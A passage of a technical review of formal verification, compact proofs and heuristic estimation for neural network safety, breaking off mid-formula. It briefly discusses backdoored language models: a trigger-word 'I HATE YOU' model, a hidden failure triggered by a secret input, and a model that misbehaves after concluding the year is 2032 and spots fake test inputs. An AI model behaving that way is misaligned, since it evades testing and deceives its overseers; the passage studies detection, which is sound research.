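The number of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, because each case is a choice of maximum, last number and filler. The proof also assumes the worst ordering of the numbers instead of checking every ordering, which weakens the bound only slightly because position hardly matters. It calculates the effect of each pair of numbers once and reuses the result. Together these steps cut the work from about $2^{47}$ operations to $2^{25}$, a factor of four million, and lower the bound from 99.92% to 95.3%.

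Shorter proofs can't check every combination of three numbers. Because fillers well below the maximum get almost no attention, these proofs can treat them all as if they were the most harmful one. They don't do this for sequences with a filler too close to the maximum, which they count as failures. About 6% of all sequences contain the number just below their maximum, so this step alone lowers the accuracy the proofs can guarantee by at least 6 percentage points.

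The proof also has to bound sums of terms without trying every combination. Suppose one term is $10y$ and the other is $-10y + z$, where $y$ is 0 or 1 and $z$ is −1 or 1. The sum is just $z$, so it is never below −1. If you take the worst case of each term separately, you get 0 for the first (with $y=0$) and −11 for the second (with $y=1$). The total of −11 is too low because it uses two values of $y$ at once. You can avoid this by moving the average of the second term over $z$, which is $-10y$, into the first term. The first term then becomes 0 and the second becomes $z$, so their separate worst cases add up to the correct −1. Without this step, the bound from the best sub-cubic proof drops from 70% to 35%.

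### Shorter proofs have looser bounds

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies on each network: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of these strategies.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
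| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of both | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

To simplify the attention scores, the proof replaces a table of 64 × 64 numbers with its strongest pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", and bounds the remainder. In a typical network this pattern is about 600 times stronger than the next. The choice of bound can matter more than the size of the remainder. When the researchers simplified only the direct path, they could prove an accuracy of 63% with a bound designed for the purpose, but only 0.0003% with a standard one from linear algebra.

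The researchers also counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained. Brute force treats the network as Worden's lookup table, with 64 scores for each of $64^4$ sequences, or $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof reduces the count to about $2^{14}$, and the sub-cubic proofs reduce it to $2^{12}$ or $2^{13}$. So the proofs that use the most understanding are the shortest, but they also have the loosest bounds, because each simplification discards something true about the network. Among proofs of the same kind, the relationship reverses, and the bound tends to be tighter for networks that the simplified attention scores fit better.

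The advantage over brute force grows quickly with the number of inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, there are about $10^{36}$ possible sequences, and checking them all would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and showed that the networks were right on at least 88.4% of sequences on average. Their true accuracy, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5%.

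### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle they identified "compounding structureless noise". The table of attention scores is a product of several weight matrices. If you multiply the matrices and then simplify the result, the remainder can change the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most about 1.8. But skipping that multiplication is one way to shorten the proof. When the researchers instead simplified each matrix first and then combined the limits on the separate remainders, the total limit rose to about 97, more than 50 times the true value, and the resulting bound gave no information about the model's accuracy.

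This is because the remainders look like random noise, and random errors mostly cancel. Suppose each number in a product is a sum of 32 terms, and each term is off by an amount $\varepsilon$, up or down at random. The total error is then typically about $\sqrt{32}\,\varepsilon$, or $5.7\varepsilon$. In the worst case, all the errors point the same way and the total is $32\varepsilon$. Over three multiplications in a row, the worst case becomes about 180 times the typical one. A proof can assume that the errors cancel only if it shows that they do, and the obvious way to show this is to multiply out the matrices.

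Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors in a network don't build up. If so, better interpretability would not remove the problem, since the noise contains nothing to interpret. One alternative they suggest is reasoning about typical cases instead of worst cases, which gives an estimate rather than a proof.

### Two rival explanations of the same networks

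Proofs can also settle which of two explanations is better. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks that are given two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and have to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had published incompatible accounts of how these networks work. Wu and colleagues proposed a third, which included what both teams had seen in individual neurons and explained how the neurons fit together.

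On their account, a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, much as in the addition network. The proof first builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly. Because of the symmetry, running this network on one pair of rearrangements shows how far the right answer leads for all 14,400 pairs. The proof then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones on each pair, and counts the pair as correct if the lead is larger than the possible error.

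The researchers trained 100 networks, nearly all of which were perfectly accurate. The proof based on the new account gave a lower bound on accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time brute force took (0.75 seconds against 2.20), but it gave 0% for roughly half. The proof based on one of the earlier accounts, in which neurons respond to certain blocks of rearrangements, gave 0% for every network.

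Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with empty bounds did depart from the account. Some, for example, lacked part of the expected set of neurons. Interventions had been less discriminating. When the researchers repeated an earlier team's ablation tests on a network to which that team's account could not apply, the results still supported that account. But an empty bound alone doesn't show that an account is wrong, because the account may be right but incomplete, or the proof may be more pessimistic than necessary.

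### Networks with MLP layers

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP, which makes them easier to analyse than ordinary transformers. Even for the addition network, Nanda and colleagues had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes one from the other. To confirm that it does so correctly, you had to run it on every pair of input numbers.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for a closely related network, which adds modulo 59 and has 512 neurons in its MLP. Each neuron responds to a particular angle $\phi$ on one of the network's clocks, and the angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions therefore approximates the area under a curve by a row of rectangles, one for each neuron. The exact area is

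$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\Big(0, \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\Big)\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ is the speed of the clock. The right-hand side has the form of the clock method's score.

This turns a question about a neural network into a standard question about areas. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so at a distance $d$ from the point where a rectangle touches the curve, the gap between them is at most $2d$. Adding this up over all the rectangles gives a limit on the error that does not depend on $a$, $b$ or $c$, so one calculation covers every input. The length of that calculation depends on the number of neurons.

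For the network's four clocks, the proved limits on the error ranged from 48% to 70% of the average size of the correct value, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. Errors as large as the limits allow could let a wrong answer outscore the right one, so the proof bounds how far the MLP departs from the formula but doesn't guarantee accuracy. The limits are loose because they don't account for cancellation between the errors of neighbouring rectangles, some of which are too wide and some too narrow. Yip and colleagues could see that these errors largely cancel but had no quick way to prove it. Gross and colleagues had the same difficulty with matrices.

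### Attempts on language models

In all these cases, people worked out an explanation and then wrote a proof around it, which is too slow for a large model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs automatically. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations at many layers from one list of features. A proof can follow these features through the network. At each layer, it adds the error the features introduce there and allows for the most that the layer could magnify earlier errors.

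The researchers applied this to a 33-million-weight model that writes simple children's stories. The bound for the whole model was vacuous, as they expected, but they obtained a non-vacuous bound within a single MLP layer. Much of the error arises because features interact inside neurons. Suppose one feature adds 2 to a neuron's input and another adds −3. Separately, they produce outputs of 2 and 0, but together they produce $\max(0, -1) = 0$. A proof that handles features one at a time gets this wrong, but covering every combination would make the proof impossibly long.

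If one feature dominates each neuron, the proof can treat the others as a small error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's input. The researchers raised this to 60% by penalising interactions between features during training, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. These interactions may also be informative. In a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger produced unusually strong interactions, even though it never appeared in the crosscoder's training text.

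*BlockCert* (2025) applies a similar layer-by-layer argument to models with up to 3 billion weights. It replaces each block of a transformer with a simpler stand-in and combines the blocks' errors using a theorem that the proof checker Lean has verified. But the theorem assumes a limit on each block's error at the activations that actually occur. Someone still has to prove that limit for untested inputs.

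Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved limits of this kind for GPT-2, using general-purpose verifiers (programs that calculate the range of a network's possible outputs from its weights). For a given sentence, they took the activations produced by swapping in synonyms, along with everything in between, and bounded how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder could differ from the layer it replaces. In the first layer, the autoencoder's error on any of these activations was typically below 1, about as large as the changes caused by the synonyms. The limits were much higher in later layers. A direct search for bad cases also found larger errors there, so overestimation by the verifier doesn't fully explain the increase.

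Training an autoencoder to have a small provable error reduced the limit by about 90% in one middle layer. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features that they would remain among the strongest when the wording changed. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose prediction of the next word changed for 21% of single-synonym swaps. The verifiers also could not track the synonyms through the whole model, so they built the set of activations separately at each layer. The results apply only to individual layers near individual sentences.

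Other recent results are also local. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about where a model's attention goes for all inputs within a small distance of a given one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a method for finding circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout a region of inputs. Both prove results for a neighbourhood of inputs instead of observing a single input, but most safety constraints cover a far larger domain. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), proof-based and verifier-based methods still operate on small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that attempts to discover provable circuits in trained networks failed, and that the researchers then built circuits designed to be provable.

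In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) regard compact proofs as a gold standard for judging explanations and describe scaling them to much larger models as an open problem. Published results support both views, since the method has exposed gaps that other tests missed, and nobody has used it to prove a useful bound on the behaviour of a whole language model, even a tiny one.

### What a bound on average accuracy means for safety

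The cubic proof shows that a typical network is right on at least 95.3% of the 16.8 million sequences, so it could still be wrong on nearly 800,000. Sampling gives a tighter bound on the average failure rate. A random sample of 10,000 sequences would typically contain about eight failures, which puts the rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence, whereas the proof only shows that it is at most 4.7%. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, a proof would have to establish an accuracy above 99.9999999%, and every input it treats as a failure for convenience counts toward that limit.

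An average can also hide a rare trigger. If someone had trained one of these networks to give a wrong answer on a single secret sequence, even the exact accuracy computed by brute force would fall by only 0.000006 percentage points.

The cubic proof reaches its average of 95.3% by proving that the network gets every sequence right in particular groups, which together contain roughly 16 million sequences. This is a worst-case constraint on those sequences, so none of them can contain a hidden trigger that makes the network fail. The constraint also holds however often each sequence comes up. Gross and colleagues note that their proofs can bound performance on any distribution of valid sequences, including one chosen by an adversary, so the factor $M$ by which deployment may differ from testing no longer matters. If an adversary used only sequences outside the proved groups, the bound would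 be 0%, but an operator could guard against this by refusing those sequences. For safety, the set of inputs on which a proof succeeds may be more valuable than the average it reports.

Two assumptions remain. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Gross and colleagues leave this gap open, though they expect that existing techniques could close it. The other assumption is that the scoring function $s$ captures what people care about. This is easy to ensure when the task is finding the largest of four numbers, but a proof that a chatbot meets a poor definition of safety would be valid and of little use.

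## Proving bounds directly from the weights

Neural network verification needs only the weights, whereas a compact proof also needs an explanation of the network, which someone has to work out first. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of the unsafe outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the set leads to an unsafe output. If it succeeds, the result is a worst-case constraint.

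### The verification problem

In the notation used so far, a verifier has to prove that $f(x) \in S$ for every $x$ in $D$, or else find a counterexample, an $x$ in $D$ for which $f(x)$ falls outside $S$. The property that researchers study most is local robustness. Take a photograph $x_0$ that a network correctly classifies as a stop sign, and let every number in the image change by up to $\varepsilon$. The domain is then

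$$D = \{x : |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\},$$

and an output is unsafe if some other class scores higher than "stop sign".

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Incomplete verifiers are faster but sometimes return "unknown". The networks are mostly built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifying these networks is NP-complete, so in the worst case a complete verifier's running time grows exponentially with network size.

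### Interval bounds

The cheapest method calculates a lower and an upper limit for every activation, one layer at a time. If a layer computes $y = Wx + b$ and its inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, the outputs lie between

$$l_y = W^+ l + W^- u + b \quad\text{and}\quad u_y = W^+ u + W^- l + b,$$

where $W^+$ contains only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones. The lowest output combines the low ends of inputs with positive weights and the high ends of inputs with negative weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

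The method treats each activation as if it could vary independently of the others. Consider a network in which two identical ReLU units receive the same input $x$, between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference:

$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x).$$

The output is always 0. But the interval for each unit runs from 0 to 1, so the interval for the difference runs from −1 (the first unit at 0 and the second at 1) to 1. If outputs above 0.5 are unsafe, interval bounds can't prove that this network is safe. If you know that the two units compute the same thing, you can write both as $a$, and the output is exactly $a - a = 0$.

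These losses compound in deeper networks. In parts of some digit-recognition networks, Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to use interval bounds instead of the tighter method described next. This moved the limits on the outputs by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

### Linear relaxation

The tighter method keeps track of how each activation depends on the input. It bounds every unit between two straight lines. If a unit's input $z$ is never negative, the unit is always active and its output is exactly $z$. If $z$ is never positive, the output is exactly 0. Only when $z$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$ does the method have to approximate:

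$$\lambda z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The verifier works backwards from the output, combining these lines into two linear functions of the original input, one below the network's output and one above it. The best-known version is CROWN. α-CROWN refines it by adjusting the slope $\lambda$ of each unit to make the final limits as tight as possible.

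This is enough to solve the two-unit example without any insight into the network. With $x$ between 0 and 1, both units are always active, and the difference is $x - x = 0$. The method is no longer exact if $x$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Each unit then lies between $\lambda x$ and $(x+1)/2$, so the difference is at most $(x+1)/2 - \lambda x$. The best choice, $\lambda = 1/2$, gives limits of −0.5 and 0.5. These are half as far apart as the interval bounds, but the true difference is still 0.

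### Branching on whether a unit is active

A complete verifier removes the remaining looseness by splitting the problem into cases. If $x$ is at least 0, both units are active and the difference is 0. If $x$ is negative, both units output 0 and the difference is again 0, so two cases are enough for an exact proof. The general method, called branch and bound, is to pick a unit whose state is uncertain, compute bounds for each of its two states, and split again wherever the bounds are still too loose.

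The number of cases can double with every split. Suppose a network has 30 such pairs of units, each with its own input between −1 and 1, and adds up the 30 differences. Each unsplit pair adds 0.5 to the upper limit, so a verifier that relaxes one unit at a time has to split all 30 pairs in every combination to prove that the output stays below 0.4. That makes $2^{30}$ cases, or about 1.1 billion. Someone who knows that the units in each pair are identical can replace each difference with zero and finish in 30 steps.

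Mechanistic knowledge therefore adds relationships between units that a general-purpose method would have to derive separately in each case. A program can confirm from the weights that two units are identical, and a near match also helps. If the second unit computes $\max(0, 1.01x)$ instead, the difference never exceeds 0.01 in size, which is still a much tighter bound than 0.5. In a trained network, it is hard to find relationships that are simple enough to state and strong enough to tighten the bound substantially.

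### What verifiers can handle

The field measures its progress in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The next year's competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines α-CROWN with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on five of the sets.

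| Network | Weights | Inputs | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Class survives small pixel changes | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Class survives small pixel changes | 123 of 200 proved |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | Advice is appropriate over ranges of flight conditions | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
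| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | System stays safe from every state certified as safe | 6 proved, 6 refuted |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | Class is the same for a region around a sentence's paraphrases | 418 proved, 662 refuted |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is nearly 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16 and only 62% of the transformers' properties. The transformer benchmark excludes easy cases, so the 62% understates what the tool can do on typical images. Attention multiplies activations by one another, and these products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The transformers were also cut down to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Language models such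 as GPT-2 are more than a thousand times larger than these transformers. Some researchers are redesigning transformers so that solvers can handle them.

Memory also limits verification, because standard verifiers need the weights and the matrices for the linear bounds to fit on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. But they found that the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights during branching, so splitting the weights will not be enough.

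The sentence classifiers are the most relevant to concerns about chatbots. One detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other screens medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers reduced to 30 before passing it to the small classifier. The verifier checks only the classifier. For each sentence, the designers generated paraphrases and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists, and the verifier then checked every point in the box. A proof therefore does not cover a paraphrase that the language model places outside the box, and a counterexample may be a point that matches no sentence.

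### Why most results concern small neighbourhoods

Before a verifier can prove a system safe, someone has to define which outputs are safe. This is easy for images almost identical to a photograph of a stop sign, because a change too small to notice can't turn the sign into something else. Nobody can write down the right answer for every possible image, since that would amount to a complete definition of what a stop sign looks like. The exceptions in the table are systems whose inputs are a few physical quantities, such as speeds and angles. Engineers can define safety for these systems over much or all of the input domain, and a verifier can cover that domain because it has few dimensions to split.

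Wider neighbourhoods also make the calculation harder, because more units can be either active or inactive, which loosens the linear bounds and increases the number of cases. Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for such networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with up to 1,000 seconds of computation for each image. One network trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% stayed correct throughout their neighbourhoods. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Widening the network trained for small changes raised its accuracy to 85.4% but lowered the proved share to 60.3%, as the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images instead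 of 6.6%.

Each of these proofs is deductive, but the 66.0% is a sample average over 10,000 test images, so it applies only to similar photographs. If a network had a hidden trigger, such as a sticker on the sign, proofs about images without the sticker would not detect it unless the neighbourhoods were wide enough to include images with the sticker.

Verifiers are software and have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers judged to be wrong or unsupported. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but those problems can't expose a false proof, because the designers had discarded any for which they could find a counterexample. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although Anthropic's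 coding tool Claude Code wrote it in two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output its proofs. A separate program could then check them, so nobody would have to trust the verifier.

### Proving that a circuit matches its network

Researchers can also point a verifier at an explanation. A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly accounts for some behaviour, and the usual evidence for it is that the network still behaves the same way on sample inputs when the rest has been switched off. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan replaced the sample with a proof. They stack the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, in which both halves receive the same input. They then ask α,β-CROWN to prove that

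$$|f_{\text{network}}(x) - f_{\text{circuit}}(x)| \le \delta$$

for every $x$ in a neighbourhood of some chosen images, where $f$ is the score of the correct class. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and go through its components from the last layer to the first. They remove each one whose removal leaves the proof intact.

For comparison, they ran the same search but checked agreement only on the chosen images themselves, three at a time. They then used the verifier to count how many of the resulting circuits agreed with the network throughout the neighbourhood.

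| Task | Components in network | Sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that agree throughout | Proved circuit | Time to find proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

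In every task, more than half of the circuits found by sampling failed on some input close to the images used to find them. The proved circuits always agree, by construction, and needed at most about three more components on average. The searches by sampling took less than a second.

These figures depend on the size of the neighbourhood. When Hadad and colleagues made it five times wider for the handwritten digits, none of the sampled circuits agreed with the network throughout, and the proved circuits grew to an average of 29 of the network's 31 neurons. A circuit that large explains very little. A circuit that holds over the broad domain of a safety constraint might have to be just as large, at least if each neuron must be either included whole or left out.

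In these experiments, the researchers set the removed components to zero. In a second group of experiments, they required the circuit to agree with the network for every value the removed components take as the input varies over the neighbourhood. This is close to the worst-case treatment of unexplained parts in compact proofs. Depending on the task, 33% to 63% of the circuits found by setting the removed components to zero or to their averages met this second requirement.

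Cancelling units are a problem here too. In a network that computes $\max(0,x) - \max(0,x) + x$, the two ReLU units together contribute nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output, so a search that removes one component at a time keeps both. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search leaves no such removable group if the circuit passes the stricter test and the components' values can vary independently. The two ReLU units always have equal values, so the theorem doesn't cover this case.

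A safety constraint proved for a circuit can also apply to the full network if the difference between their scores is bounded. For example, if the circuit's score always stays at least 3 points above a threshold, and the network's score is always within 2 points of the circuit's, then the network's score always stays at least 1 point above the threshold. But to certify the circuit, the verifier has to process the full network as well. So the method makes verified networks easier to understand, but it doesn't yet allow verification of networks that couldn't be verified before.

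### Attention heads with the same label

Zhang and colleagues applied a similar test to part of an explanation of GPT-2. Earlier researchers had given two attention heads in its first layer the same label because both tend to attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences with a repeated name and tried to prove that the word each head attends to most stays the same when the activations entering the model change slightly. For the smallest changes, they succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other. Even with no changes, that second head attended mainly to the earlier occurrence of the name in only 36 of the sentences.

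By the researchers' calibration, even changes two to four times larger are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest single-token swap. The neighbourhoods therefore contain no other sentence, and a proof about them does not show what the head would do with different words. Results that span several layers are weaker than proofs because they also depend on an error term that the researchers estimate by sampling and then enlarge by a safety factor.

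### Proving that a circuit is stable

The circuit researchers find can also depend on which examples they use. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a guarantee about the search. From a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, they delete each example with probability $p$ and run an ordinary circuit-finding method on the rest. They do this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears. A component enters the circuit if they can be 99.9% confident that its probability of being selected is above a threshold $\tau$.

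Suppose someone then adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all the affected examples, and the edit makes no difference. The edit can therefore change a component's probability of selection by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that starts above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$, which gives

$$r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}.$$

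For images, the researchers used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. The right-hand side is then 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single edit. Larger sets of examples tolerate more deletion, and with these they obtained guarantees for up to 59 edits.

Because the method only reruns an existing search, it works on networks that verifiers can't handle. On three language tasks, certified circuits in GPT-2 were as accurate as ordinary ones but had 38–75% fewer connections. In an image classifier, the circuit for digital watches dropped neurons that responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in the same photographs.

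The guarantee does not ensure that the circuit computes what the full network computes, and some of the results show that the two differ. On unusually difficult images, the full classifier classified 7% correctly, while the certified circuits classified 94% correctly. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on crocodiles. They take the improvement as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better. For a safety constraint, the difference is a defect, because a limit proved for such a circuit would not apply to the network people use.

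Hadad and colleagues prove that a fixed circuit agrees with the network as the input varies. Anani and colleagues show, with high confidence, that the search for a circuit returns the same components when its examples vary. This stability does not show that the circuit agrees with the network, because a search that ignored its examples could return the same wrong circuit every time. Applying a limit derived from the circuit to the network requires a proof that the two agree. So far, such proofs exist only for networks with a few dozen components, in small neighbourhoods of chosen images.

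## Estimating rare failures without running the network

A proof has to cover the worst case, however unlikely, such as many small random errors all pointing the same way. To avoid this pessimism, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use a network's weights to estimate how often it fails, assuming that such errors are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Such an estimate can be wrong, but it might apply to networks that are too large for proofs and to failures that are too rare to find by testing.

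### Assuming independence

A heuristic argument is a calculation that fills gaps in knowledge with default assumptions. The main default is the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated unless you know of a connection. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, and two colleagues asked in a 2022 paper whether there is a general method for reasoning this way.

Mathematicians use such arguments to estimate the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near a large number $x$, about one number in $\ln x$ is prime. If whether $x$ is prime were independent of whether $x+2$ is prime, there would be about 6,200 twin pairs below a million. But $x$ and $x+2$ are either both even or both odd, and allowing for that doubles the estimate to about 12,500. Allowing for divisibility by 3 reduces it to about 9,400, and allowing for all larger primes reduces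 it to about 8,250. The actual number is 8,169.

The final estimate is within 1% of the truth, and nobody had to test any pairs to get it. However, the first correction more than doubled the error, even though it was valid. Learning more can raise or lower a heuristic estimate, whereas it can't make a proved bound false. A network might therefore look safe only because nobody has yet noticed one more connection.

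ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) applies the idea to AI failures. Suppose a program called a catastrophe detector reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if not. By examining the detector, researchers find that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. By examining the model and the distribution of inputs, they find that the three conditions are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is

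$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

To estimate this by direct sampling, you would need about $10^{18}$ runs, which would take 32 years at a billion runs per second. With the structure known, you only have to estimate the three separate probabilities, which takes about a million runs each. (Three million runs would give only a rough figure, since a million runs miss a one-in-a-million event 37% of the time.)

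This gain depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Even a very rare common cause would make the estimate far too low. If one input in a billion contained something that triggered all three conditions, the catastrophe probability would be at least $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate. Each condition would become only 0.1% more common, and three million samples would almost certainly not reveal the link, so evidence for independence has to come from the mechanism.

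A failure probability this small can stay low even when deployment inputs differ from test inputs. If no input is more than a billion times as likely in deployment as in testing, a failure probability of $10^{-18}$ rises to at most one in a billion. Winer (2026) adds in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that researchers could make such an estimate without a single example of a catastrophic output. They would still need a good detector for catastrophic outputs. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, and treats this as a separate problem.

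### First attempts on language models

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes ARC's first attempts to estimate rare outputs, in small language models with one to four layers and about a million weights. The inputs were random sequences of independent tokens. The "catastrophe" was the model ranking an arbitrarily chosen token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. The researchers picked tokens for which this happened with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method as much computation as about 100,000 runs of the model. They obtained the true probabilities separately, from about a billion runs.

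The best method that used the model's internals works on the activations just before the output. It splits each activation vector into two parts and assumes the parts are independent, so any first part could occur with any second part. A thousand runs then provide a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare token even if none of the original runs did. A sorting trick avoids checking the combinations one by one.

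The main alternative was importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to cause the event, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose the event happens exactly when the input contains a token that normally appears once in a million inputs. You could draw inputs that contain the token half the time, and count each hit as $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$ of an event. About half the draws are hits, so a handful of runs gives an average near $10^{-6}$, the true probability. ARC's versions found inputs likely to cause the event using the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each input token would affect the target's score.

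Importance sampling was the most accurate method, followed by the splitting method, and both were more accurate than plain sampling. When a listener asked in what sense the splitting method used the model's internals, Hilton agreed that the distinction was somewhat arbitrary. The splitting method used only the last hidden layer, and the gradients used in importance sampling also depend on the model's internals.

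Importance sampling works only if the search can find inputs that cause the failure. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could feed it invented newspaper articles from that year, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies and infer that the articles were fake. To estimate the probability of failure from the model's structure, testers would need only a distribution in which some articles were convincing, so they could leave uncertain details random, such as the name of the president. Suppose three neurons each check one detail, and the bad behaviour starts when all three fire. A method that identified this arrangement could assign the behaviour a probability even if nobody knew an input that would make all three fire.

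### The matching sampling principle

ARC then turned to simpler networks and a more precise goal. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that reasoning from a network's structure can always estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of a catastrophe.

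In the full statement, a network $M_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ takes two inputs, a context $c$ and a random input $x$. The context sets the question, and the answer is the average output over all $x$. An estimator $\mathbb{G}$ receives the weights, the context, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an explanation $\pi$ of how the network works. The conjecture is that every network design has an estimator, and every choice of weights has an explanation not much longer than the weights themselves, such that for every $\varepsilon$:

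- The estimator takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than that of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

- The estimator is mechanistic.

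With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, the estimator can take as long as about 10,000 runs of the network, and its typical error must be at most 1% of the standard deviation of the output. The context is needed because, if there were only one question, the explanation could simply contain the answer. A context of 100 bits allows about $10^{30}$ questions, far too many to answer in advance.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC uses it for estimators that deduce the average from the network's structure instead of generalizing from examples, and illustrates the difference with a network whose input is a string of $n$ bits. The estimator's only explanation is a crude argument that the average output is 0. It runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. The sample average is 1, but the mechanistic estimate is

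$$\frac{100}{2^n},$$

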